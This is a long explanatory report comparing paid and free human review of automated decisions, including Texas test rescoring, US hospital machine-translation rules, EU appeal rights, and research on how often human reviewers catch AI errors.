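Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had a person rescore a student's essay for free if the student is within one point of the next performance level on a reading test. State law will require this from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces STAAR, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Districts will still be able to request other rescores, and the state will still pay for any that raise a score.

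The free rescore removes the financial risk for the students with the most to gain from a single point. It doesn't help students who are two points short, and one district told the Tribune that it now uses its paid requests for those students. It also covers only the long essays, so a district that disputes the score on a short written answer still has to risk the fee.

The state made a separate, larger correction in 2026, giving about 27,200 students extra credit on their reading tests, roughly twice as many as gained from that year's rescores. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that the credit was for "text entry" questions, in which the student types a number, a word or a short phrase. Kobersky said the automated scoring engine hadn't marked any of them.

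The changes came from a yearly review in which subject experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the original marking rules. If the right answer is "first", for example, they may decide to accept "ferst". The state reviewed more than 1.6 million exams from grades six to eight and the first high school English course, and raised the scores on 1.7% of them and lowered none. Nine campuses and five districts got a better rating as a result.

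Once the experts had decided that "ferst" was acceptable, the state could give the credit to every student who had typed it. No district had to notice the problem, choose students or risk $50. Essays can't be corrected as simply, because each one is different and the state can't tell from a rule change which students deserve higher scores.

The state could at least find out how often essay scores are wrong. It could pick 10,000 tests at random, split evenly among the six grades and two high school courses, and have people re-mark the essays without seeing the original scores. In the study, the new scores would have to be able to fall as well as rise. This would measure the rate of disagreement in each grade to within about three percentage points, enough to spot another third-grade problem. At $8 a test, it would cost $80,000, less than half of what Dallas alone would have owed for its failed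 requests in 2025.

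## Rules that make human review free: hospital translation and European appeals

Texas charges for a re-mark only when the score stays the same. Under two other sets of rules, users never pay for human review. In the US, a hospital that uses software to translate important medical text must have a qualified translator check the translation, at no cost to the patient. In the European Union, someone who loses a social media account can complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint.

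### What a hospital owes the patient

About 28.5 million people in the US have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). When they leave the hospital, they need to understand their discharge instructions, which cover doses, wound care and when to come back.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation (eCFR, *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*) applies this ban to translation. Machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". Discharge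 instructions will often meet all three conditions.

Language help must also be free, accurate and timely. A hospital can't make patients bring their own interpreter or pay for one, though patients may decline the help. The regulation doesn't specify when the translator must do the review, but a correction that arrives after the patient has taken the wrong dose isn't timely.

The National Health Law Program (2024) says the duty covers virtually every organisation in the health system, including hospitals, clinics, insurers and state Medicaid programmes. It took effect on 5 July 2024. Providers whose only federal money came from Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits, had until 6 May 2025 to comply, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A company that takes no federal health money, such as the maker of a translation app,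 has no such duty.

### Still in force, but rarely tested

The translation rule appears to remain in force in December 2026, although the government has weakened much of the policy around it. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the 2024 regulation's provisions on gender identity. The other provisions still apply, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces them and said in June that it would continue to protect people from discrimination based on national origin, a category that covers language.

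President Trump made English the country's official language by executive order in March 2025. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) points out that the order applies to federal agencies and can't overturn the rules for hospitals. Justice Department guidance from November 2026 also applies to federal agencies and can't overturn those rules. Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes the guidance as saying "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English."

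In July 2026, HHS stopped treating practices that disadvantage one group as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law, unless the discrimination is intentional. The change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, so the duty to review translations remains. But patients have lost one way to challenge a hospital that unintentionally serves them badly, and KFF had already warned that enforcement was likely to weaken.

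The department still enforces section 1557 in communication cases. In April it resolved two complaints involving deaf patients (HHS, 2026), and in September it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026). It doesn't appear to have announced a case about an unreviewed machine translation.

Hospitals may not be complying. Becker's Hospital Review, summarising a report from the US Commission on Civil Rights, lists overreliance on machine translation without clear quality controls among the problems in healthcare. Patients who can't read the English original are also unlikely to notice a mistranslation and report it.

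### Good in Spanish, dangerous in Somali

The need for review varies greatly by language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 34 real instruction sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital. The sheets were divided into 148 sections and translated into four languages. Other translators, who didn't know which versions came from the AI tool, graded them for errors that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

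| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets with such an error, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The gap between the Spanish sheets could easily be chance. The AI was much worse in the other languages. It translated "feeding tube" as "test tube" in a reminder about a child's care, and "changes in sensation" as "changes in poetry" in a warning about what to expect after surgery.

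More than half of the Chinese sheets translated by professionals still contained an error that could affect care. Free professional translation therefore reduces the patient's risk but leaves much of it.

The Seattle hospital chose Microsoft's conventional translation software over a large language model, partly because staff feared that a language model would invent things. They based the choice on a trial of two sheets per language. The study therefore describes a product that a careful hospital picked, but not the best AI available now.

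Older tests found a similar pattern. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google Translate's accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, about 82% for Chinese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. The number of speakers doesn't fully explain the differences, since Tagalog did better than Chinese. A language's similarity to English and the amount of translated text available for training also matter.

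### What newer models change

Language models seem to have made Spanish translation very good. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 100 real instruction sheets by Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. Two doctors and two medical interpreters, all Spanish speakers, graded them. One reviewer objected to the word for "concussion" in one translation, but the team later decided that it was acceptable. With no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate is probably below 3%.

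Wu and colleagues tested less common languages, but on a much smaller scale. They used the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate both produced potentially harmful translations in Albanian and Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none in any language, but it made only 12 translations, so a true rate of potentially harmful translations as high as 22% would be consistent with the result.

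Other studies did find potentially harmful errors by language models. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites an evaluation of 400 translations by GPT-4o in which accuracy differed significantly between languages and some errors were potentially harmful. Graders generally found the text easy to read, and fluent text can make it harder for a patient to suspect an error.

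The most recent models may have closed much of the gap. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and then back into English. They used software to score how closely the meaning matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Tagalog scored 0.950 and Haitian Creole 0.955, about the same as Spanish at 0.954. In a 2024 study, by contrast, ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more serious errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish.

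These scores don't measure how often translations cause harm. A translation that drops the word "not" or changes 5 mg to 50 mg could still score well because nearly all of its wording is intact. The documents were also cancer leaflets and vaccine information, which are more polished than a doctor's notes. On a separate measure, translations into the common languages were closer to professional versions than those into Tagalog and Haitian Creole. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference in preserved meaning doesn't prove that the languages are equal.

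Nobody seems to have repeated the Seattle study with a 2026 model. Until someone does, hospitals have good evidence that current AI is safe for Spanish but only suggestive evidence for Somali, Armenian or Haitian Creole. Hospitals also have the most trouble finding qualified reviewers for those three languages.

### The sheet that stays in English

The rule makes review free for the patient, but the hospital has to pay for it and wait for it. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation might take 90 minutes to two hours in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days, which is longer than a patient who is ready to leave will wait.

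The sheets in their study had a median length of 243 words. At a hypothetical 10 cents a word, reviewing one would cost about $24, and a hospital with 20 such patients a day would spend about $177,000 a year. The AI's draft costs almost nothing. For spoken translation, *Evaluating LingualAI* puts the cost of a ten-minute conversation at 3 or 4 cents for an AI system and $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. Reviewing a draft should be cheaper than translating from scratch. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* argues that language models could help get translations to patients in time, but that hospitals have little guidance on how to introduce them.

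In practice, many patients get no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. A hospital that hands these patients an English sheet may well be breaking the law, but it avoids the translator's fee and the delay. The patient can then photograph the sheet with a free translation app and get a Base tier translation without the hospital's involvement.

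So the rule can leave a patient with the unreviewed translation it was meant to prevent. A Spanish speaker would probably be better off with an immediate AI translation than a reviewed one that arrives three days later. But for a Somali speaker using the Seattle tool, the AI translation might be worse than an English sheet and a phone call to a nurse, because 97% of the tool's Somali translations contained an error that could affect care.

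A hospital could give patients the AI translation immediately, labelled as unchecked, and send the reviewed version later. This would help patients who have to act that evening, but it isn't clear that it would satisfy the regulation. The regulation treats all languages alike. Regulators could instead relax the review for languages in which AI has matched professionals in blind tests, which would leave translators more time for the other languages. The AI would need regular retesting in any exempted language, and hospitals would have an incentive to ask for exemptions too early.

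### Paying Meta to reach a person

A banned social media user, by contrast, notices the ban immediately but often can't find anyone to explain or reverse it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells a subscription called Meta Verified. It launched in 2023 at $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through a phone app. Subscribers get a badge, protection against impersonators and access to a support agent. Meta lets people appeal many bans without subscribing, so subscribers mainly pay to talk to someone about the problem.

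That conversation may not amount to human review. A support agent can explain the process or pass a case on, but Meta doesn't promise that the agent can overturn a ban. Users also generally can't subscribe with a disabled account. People in online forums for banned users have advised each other to buy the subscription on a second account just to reach an agent.

In June 2025, many Instagram users complained of sudden bans that they blamed on faulty AI. TechCrunch reported that appeals weren't helping them, including some who paid $14.99 a month for Meta Verified. The BBC described three people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists contacted its press office. These stories don't show how often the subscription works, since people whose accounts an agent quickly restored have little reason to contact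 a journalist.

### The free complaint in Europe

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users in the EU complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users don't need a subscription to complain. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to online platforms generally since February 2024.

The right covers removed or hidden posts, suspended accounts and lost advertising income, if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal or against its terms. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

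Software can still sort the complaints and recommend an answer. The law requires a timely decision but doesn't set a fixed number of days or specify how long a person must spend on each complaint. The account can stay closed in the meantime, and a successful complaint doesn't automatically bring compensation for lost business. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt unless they have a very large audience. Platforms can also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep sending obviously baseless ones.

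A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body certified under article 21, which must be free or charge the user only a nominal fee. The platform normally pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the body's decisions don't bind the platform, so it can still refuse to restore the user's account.

How well the free complaint process works also depends on what the reviewer sees. A person who sees only the same post and rule as the software could easily repeat its mistake. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram broke the law because their appeal systems didn't seem to let users explain themselves or send supporting evidence. Meta disagreed with the finding.

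### The older right in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more kinds of decision, such as those on loans and job applications, but has a higher threshold. It applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Losing an account that provides someone's income would probably count as a significant effect, but losing one used for holiday photos might not.

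The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. Laws that authorise automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

A request is free unless it is clearly unfounded or excessive. The company normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more if the case is complicated.

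Companies can avoid article 22 by involving a person earlier, so courts have had to decide how much involvement counts. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. Drivers who had just lost their income had to go to court to establish this.

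In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, and it would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as those affected can challenge them and get a human to intervene, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

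### How many people appeal, and how often they win

The European Commission says that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own free appeals systems in roughly the first two years of the Digital Services Act. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

Those 165 million are a small share of the total, because platforms report billions of restrictions a year to the Commission's public database. Many involve spam or trivial posts that nobody would bother to defend. Others may have harmed people who didn't know they could complain or assumed it was pointless. As with the Texas essays, the success rate among people who complain doesn't measure the overall error rate.

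Few users go on to appeal to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These users were presumably more determined than most, and many may have had stronger cases. Even so, the platforms evidently left many mistakes uncorrected.

No comparable figures exist for Meta Verified. Meta could publish how often it restores banned accounts for subscribers and for everyone else, which would help show whether paying improves a user's chance of getting an account back or only makes the refusal more polite.

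### Before the harm or after it

All three legal rights make human review free for the user, but they apply at different times, and different people have to start the review.

| | What starts the review | When a person looks | Cost to the user | Who can still miss out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital translation rule | The hospital uses machine translation for important text | Before the patient relies on it, if the hospital complies | Nothing | Patients who get only an English sheet |
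| Digital Services Act, article 20 | The user complains about a moderation decision | After the ban or removal | Nothing | Users who don't complain |
| GDPR, article 22 | The user contests a significant, fully automated decision | After the decision | Normally nothing | People whose case had some real human involvement, or a smaller effect |
| Meta Verified | The user subscribes and asks for help | Usually after the ban | $11.99 or more a month at launch | Anyone who can't pay or can't subscribe |

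Reviewing decisions only on request is far cheaper than reviewing them all in advance. In an invented example, a platform restricts a million accounts, 1% of them wrongly, and human review costs $1 per case and catches 60% of the errors. Reviewing every case first would cost $1 million and prevent 6,000 wrongful restrictions, at $167 each. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 wronged users complain, along with 3,000 users who deserved their restriction, reviewing the complaints would cost $4,000 and correct 600 errors, at less than $7 each. But 9,400 people would keep a restriction they didn't deserve, compared with 4,000 under advance review. Both results depend heavily on the catch rate.

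A free appeal would be almost useless for hospital translation, because the patient would first have to notice that the instructions were wrong. A patient might call about an odd phrase like "test tube" but would probably take a wrong dose that looked plausible. Waiting for a complaint makes more sense for account bans, which are easier to notice, and for restrictions on posts, most of which do little harm in the day or two before a moderator reviews them.

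Permanent bans are harder to justify on that basis. A shop that sells through Instagram can lose a month's income before it wins its appeal. Meta has already reviewed some cases in advance for the prominent users in its cross-check programme. In the example above, if 2% of the million restrictions were permanent bans, checking them all first would cost $20,000.

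## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Most of the invented examples so far assume that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, which may be too high. In several experiments, professionals caught between a fifth and a half of the mistakes in an AI system's output.

The table uses the numbers from the first example, in which the AI gets 4% of cases wrong, each error costs the user $500 and a review costs $60.

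| | No review | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per user | $20 | $8 | $16 |
| Average saving from the review | None | $12 | $4 |
| Uncorrected errors per 100,000 users | 4,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Stake at which the review pays for itself | Not applicable | $2,500 | $7,500 |

For a user with $5,000 at stake, the better reviewer saves $120, twice the $60 fee. The worse reviewer saves only $40, so the upgrade costs more than it saves, but the price and the report look the same with either reviewer.

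The lower catch rate also changes which cases a firm would review if it had to pay for errors itself. At $10 a case, reviewing all 100,000 cases would cost $1 million and prevent only $400,000 in losses. Reviewing just the riskiest fifth, which contains three quarters of the errors, would still make sense, because it would cost $200,000 and prevent $300,000 in losses.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

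Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The 20% and 46% are effectively catch rates, so experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. These numbers probably overstate the problem in real clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions, made far more of them wrong than a real product would,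 and had no patients depending on the answers.

Reviewers can also relax when the AI flags nothing. In a second experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without the software.

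Training doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. In a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped. Another experiment found that wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

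Time pressure makes all of this worse. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Sellers have a reason to rush them. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs the seller $10 and a two-minute review costs $2, and the customer can't tell which they got.

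Better AI can make reviewers less careful too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which recruiters given higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those given deliberately imperfect AI. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will encounter two errors a day if the AI is wrong 4% of the time, but only one every two days if it is wrong 1% of the time. After a long run of correct answers, it's easy to start approving them without really looking.

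Reviewers seem most likely to miss errors when the output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the software has marked, but that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a chatbot's financial or medical advice will be harder to review than a heart trace or a mammogram.

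In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 40 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what those policies ask. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), but warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They say reviewers need the skill to recognise a problem, the time to look for it and the power to act on it.

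Researchers still seldom test whether these conditions hold. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that the studies often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system.

### How many errors do professionals find?

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers notice. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of the smallest errors (two points off) and 55% of the largest (four points off). The higher catch rate for the largest errors is somewhat reassuring, since large errors often do more harm.

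The experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. Suppose a reviewer with the same record checks 1,000 outputs, 40 of which are wrong. The reviewer would object to about 18 of the wrong outputs and 96 of the right ones, so about five out of six objections would be mistaken. The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they disagreed with it, so a reviewer can notice an error without correcting it.

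AI "scribes" now draft notes of medical appointments for clinicians to approve. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and some of the extra errors may have been trivial or false alarms.

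The German bankers who reviewed an AI's loan advice caught just over half of its mistakes, but they also spoiled about one in five of its right answers. Another term in the residual-risk formula can account for this:

**expected loss = [error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − error rate) × spoiling rate] × loss per error − compensation**

The spoiling rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If an AI errs 4% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors but spoils 2.5% of its right answers leaves the error rate unchanged. For a reviewer who catches 20%, spoiling one right answer in 120 cancels the benefit.

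### When the reviewer has the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

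One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the AI systems for bird photographs and hotel reviews were commercial services, paying to add a human reviewer would cut the error rate on the photographs from 27% to 10% but raise it on the reviews from 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

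A hypothetical example shows why it matters that reviewers can judge when to overrule the AI. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 questions in every 100. The AI will be right on 24 of those and the reviewer on 14, so a reviewer who always overrules the AI makes the results worse. If the AI improves to 95%, the reviewer will be right in only three or four of 32 disagreements, and can still help only by identifying which ones those are.

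The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, with only small checks by the researchers, and few of the experiments measured AI alone. The studies also vary so much that the average can't predict how any particular review service will perform.

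Reviewers can trust AI too little as well as too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied what professional radiologists could see. The AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI help. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same findings.

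Reviewers may sometimes overrule an algorithm to protect their reputations. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a firm whose skilled workers are more accurate than its algorithm and whose unskilled workers are less accurate. If only skilled workers overruled the algorithm, doing so would prove their skill, so unskilled workers would start doing it too. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though mistakes could also explain that. A paid reviewer who approves everything may look unnecessary, and so could also be tempted to change something.

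### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

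The software gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after first looking at the scan without them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, gives the final results. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI-supported method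 was no more than 20% worse on this measure, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The radiologists also had much less to do. In the interim results from about 80,000 women, they made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a 44% reduction, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Those results also show where the cancers were:

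| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women got a second radiologist, and they had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Whether a woman got a second reading depended on her risk score, not on whether she could pay. If the same number of women had instead bought a second reading for reasons unrelated to their risk, they would have had only about 18 of the 244 cancers.

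Routing may not explain all of the improvement, because the software also pointed radiologists to suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues deliberately used automation bias, hoping that high scores would make radiologists more watchful and low scores would prevent false alarms. They saw no sign of harm but warned that radiologists could rely too much on the scores over time.

The trial used one AI system and a single reading centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that the AI group also had more in situ cancers, 68 compared with 45, and some of these early growths might never have caused harm. Results from other countries are similar, though. In Denmark's national programme, AI-assisted reading raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings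 and cut the workload by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

The Swedish software was good at ranking scans by risk. Many AI services instead send a case to a person when the AI reports low confidence, which ignores how much an error would cost. The benefit of reviewing one case is roughly:

**value of review = chance of error × catch rate × loss per error**

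If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing an answer with a 20% chance of a $100 error saves an average of $12, while reviewing one with a 1% chance of a $50,000 error saves an average of $300. A system that selects answers for review by confidence alone would send the first to a person and skip the second.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system in which AI agents check each other's work and can ask for a clinician. Many of the requests came when the agents were highly confident but judged the case to be high-risk. In a study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy at medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) from 40% to 60%, which still left two in five cases wrong.

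When an AI's confidence score decides which answers a person checks, the number checked can depend heavily on how the AI is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. All eight were about 70% accurate, but the same confidence cut-off flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of answers for human review. In some set-ups, the score came from a point in the text before the final answer, which may explain part of the range. If a company promises to send uncertain cases to a person, its customers therefore still know little about how many cases a person will see.

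Running the AI several times and reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that every run shares. On 191 of Yorke's questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

### Could the Base tier be safer?

As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more right answers that they might wrongly change. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors adds as many errors as they remove by wrongly changing about 0.6% of its right answers. At some point, unreviewed answers could become safer than reviewed ones.

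Some medical trials point in that direction. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

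In mammography, AI alone may already be about as good as two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, while one radiologist plus AI found 104% as many. That small difference gives no evidence that the radiologist made the AI worse. MASAI can't show how AI alone compares, because at least one radiologist read every scan. According to AJMC, Gommers has said that MASAI's results don't support replacing radiologists.

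Harm from following bad AI advice can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples more accurately with AI. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% in which the cause was adopting its mistake. This may be partly because the AI was seldom wrong, so these figures don't measure how often pathologists caught its errors.

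The "AI alone" condition in these trials differs from a Base tier because the researchers gave GPT-4 complete, well-written cases, whereas a Base tier user has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer. British adults who used chatbots to assess written medical cases did far worse than the same models did alone. A doctor who questions the patient can supply information the model lacks, and this kind of extra information helped the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The case for dropping the reviewer is therefore stronger when the reviewer would only look at the same image or text as the AI than when they would talk to the customer.

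It also depends on the AI being as good as the seller believes. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw one alert at a time couldn't notice the overall pattern, but removing them from the process would have made its errors more dangerous.

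Reviewers may also get worse over time if the AI does most of the looking. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so changes in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a reviewer's catch rate measured at a product's launch could overstate their catch rate a year later.

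## Minimum standards compared: what each costs and whom it protects

A regulator could protect people on the Base tier without requiring human review of every result. Possible rules include human review for everyone, escalation of risky cases, random audits, free appeals, provider liability, and a plain notice of what no person has checked. The table applies each rule to the invented service from earlier, which has 100,000 users. Its AI gets 4% of cases wrong, and each error costs the user $500 on average. A review costs $10 and catches 60% of errors.

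| Rule | Cases a person checks | Cost of checking and correcting | Errors corrected | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review for everyone | 100,000 | $1.0 million | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
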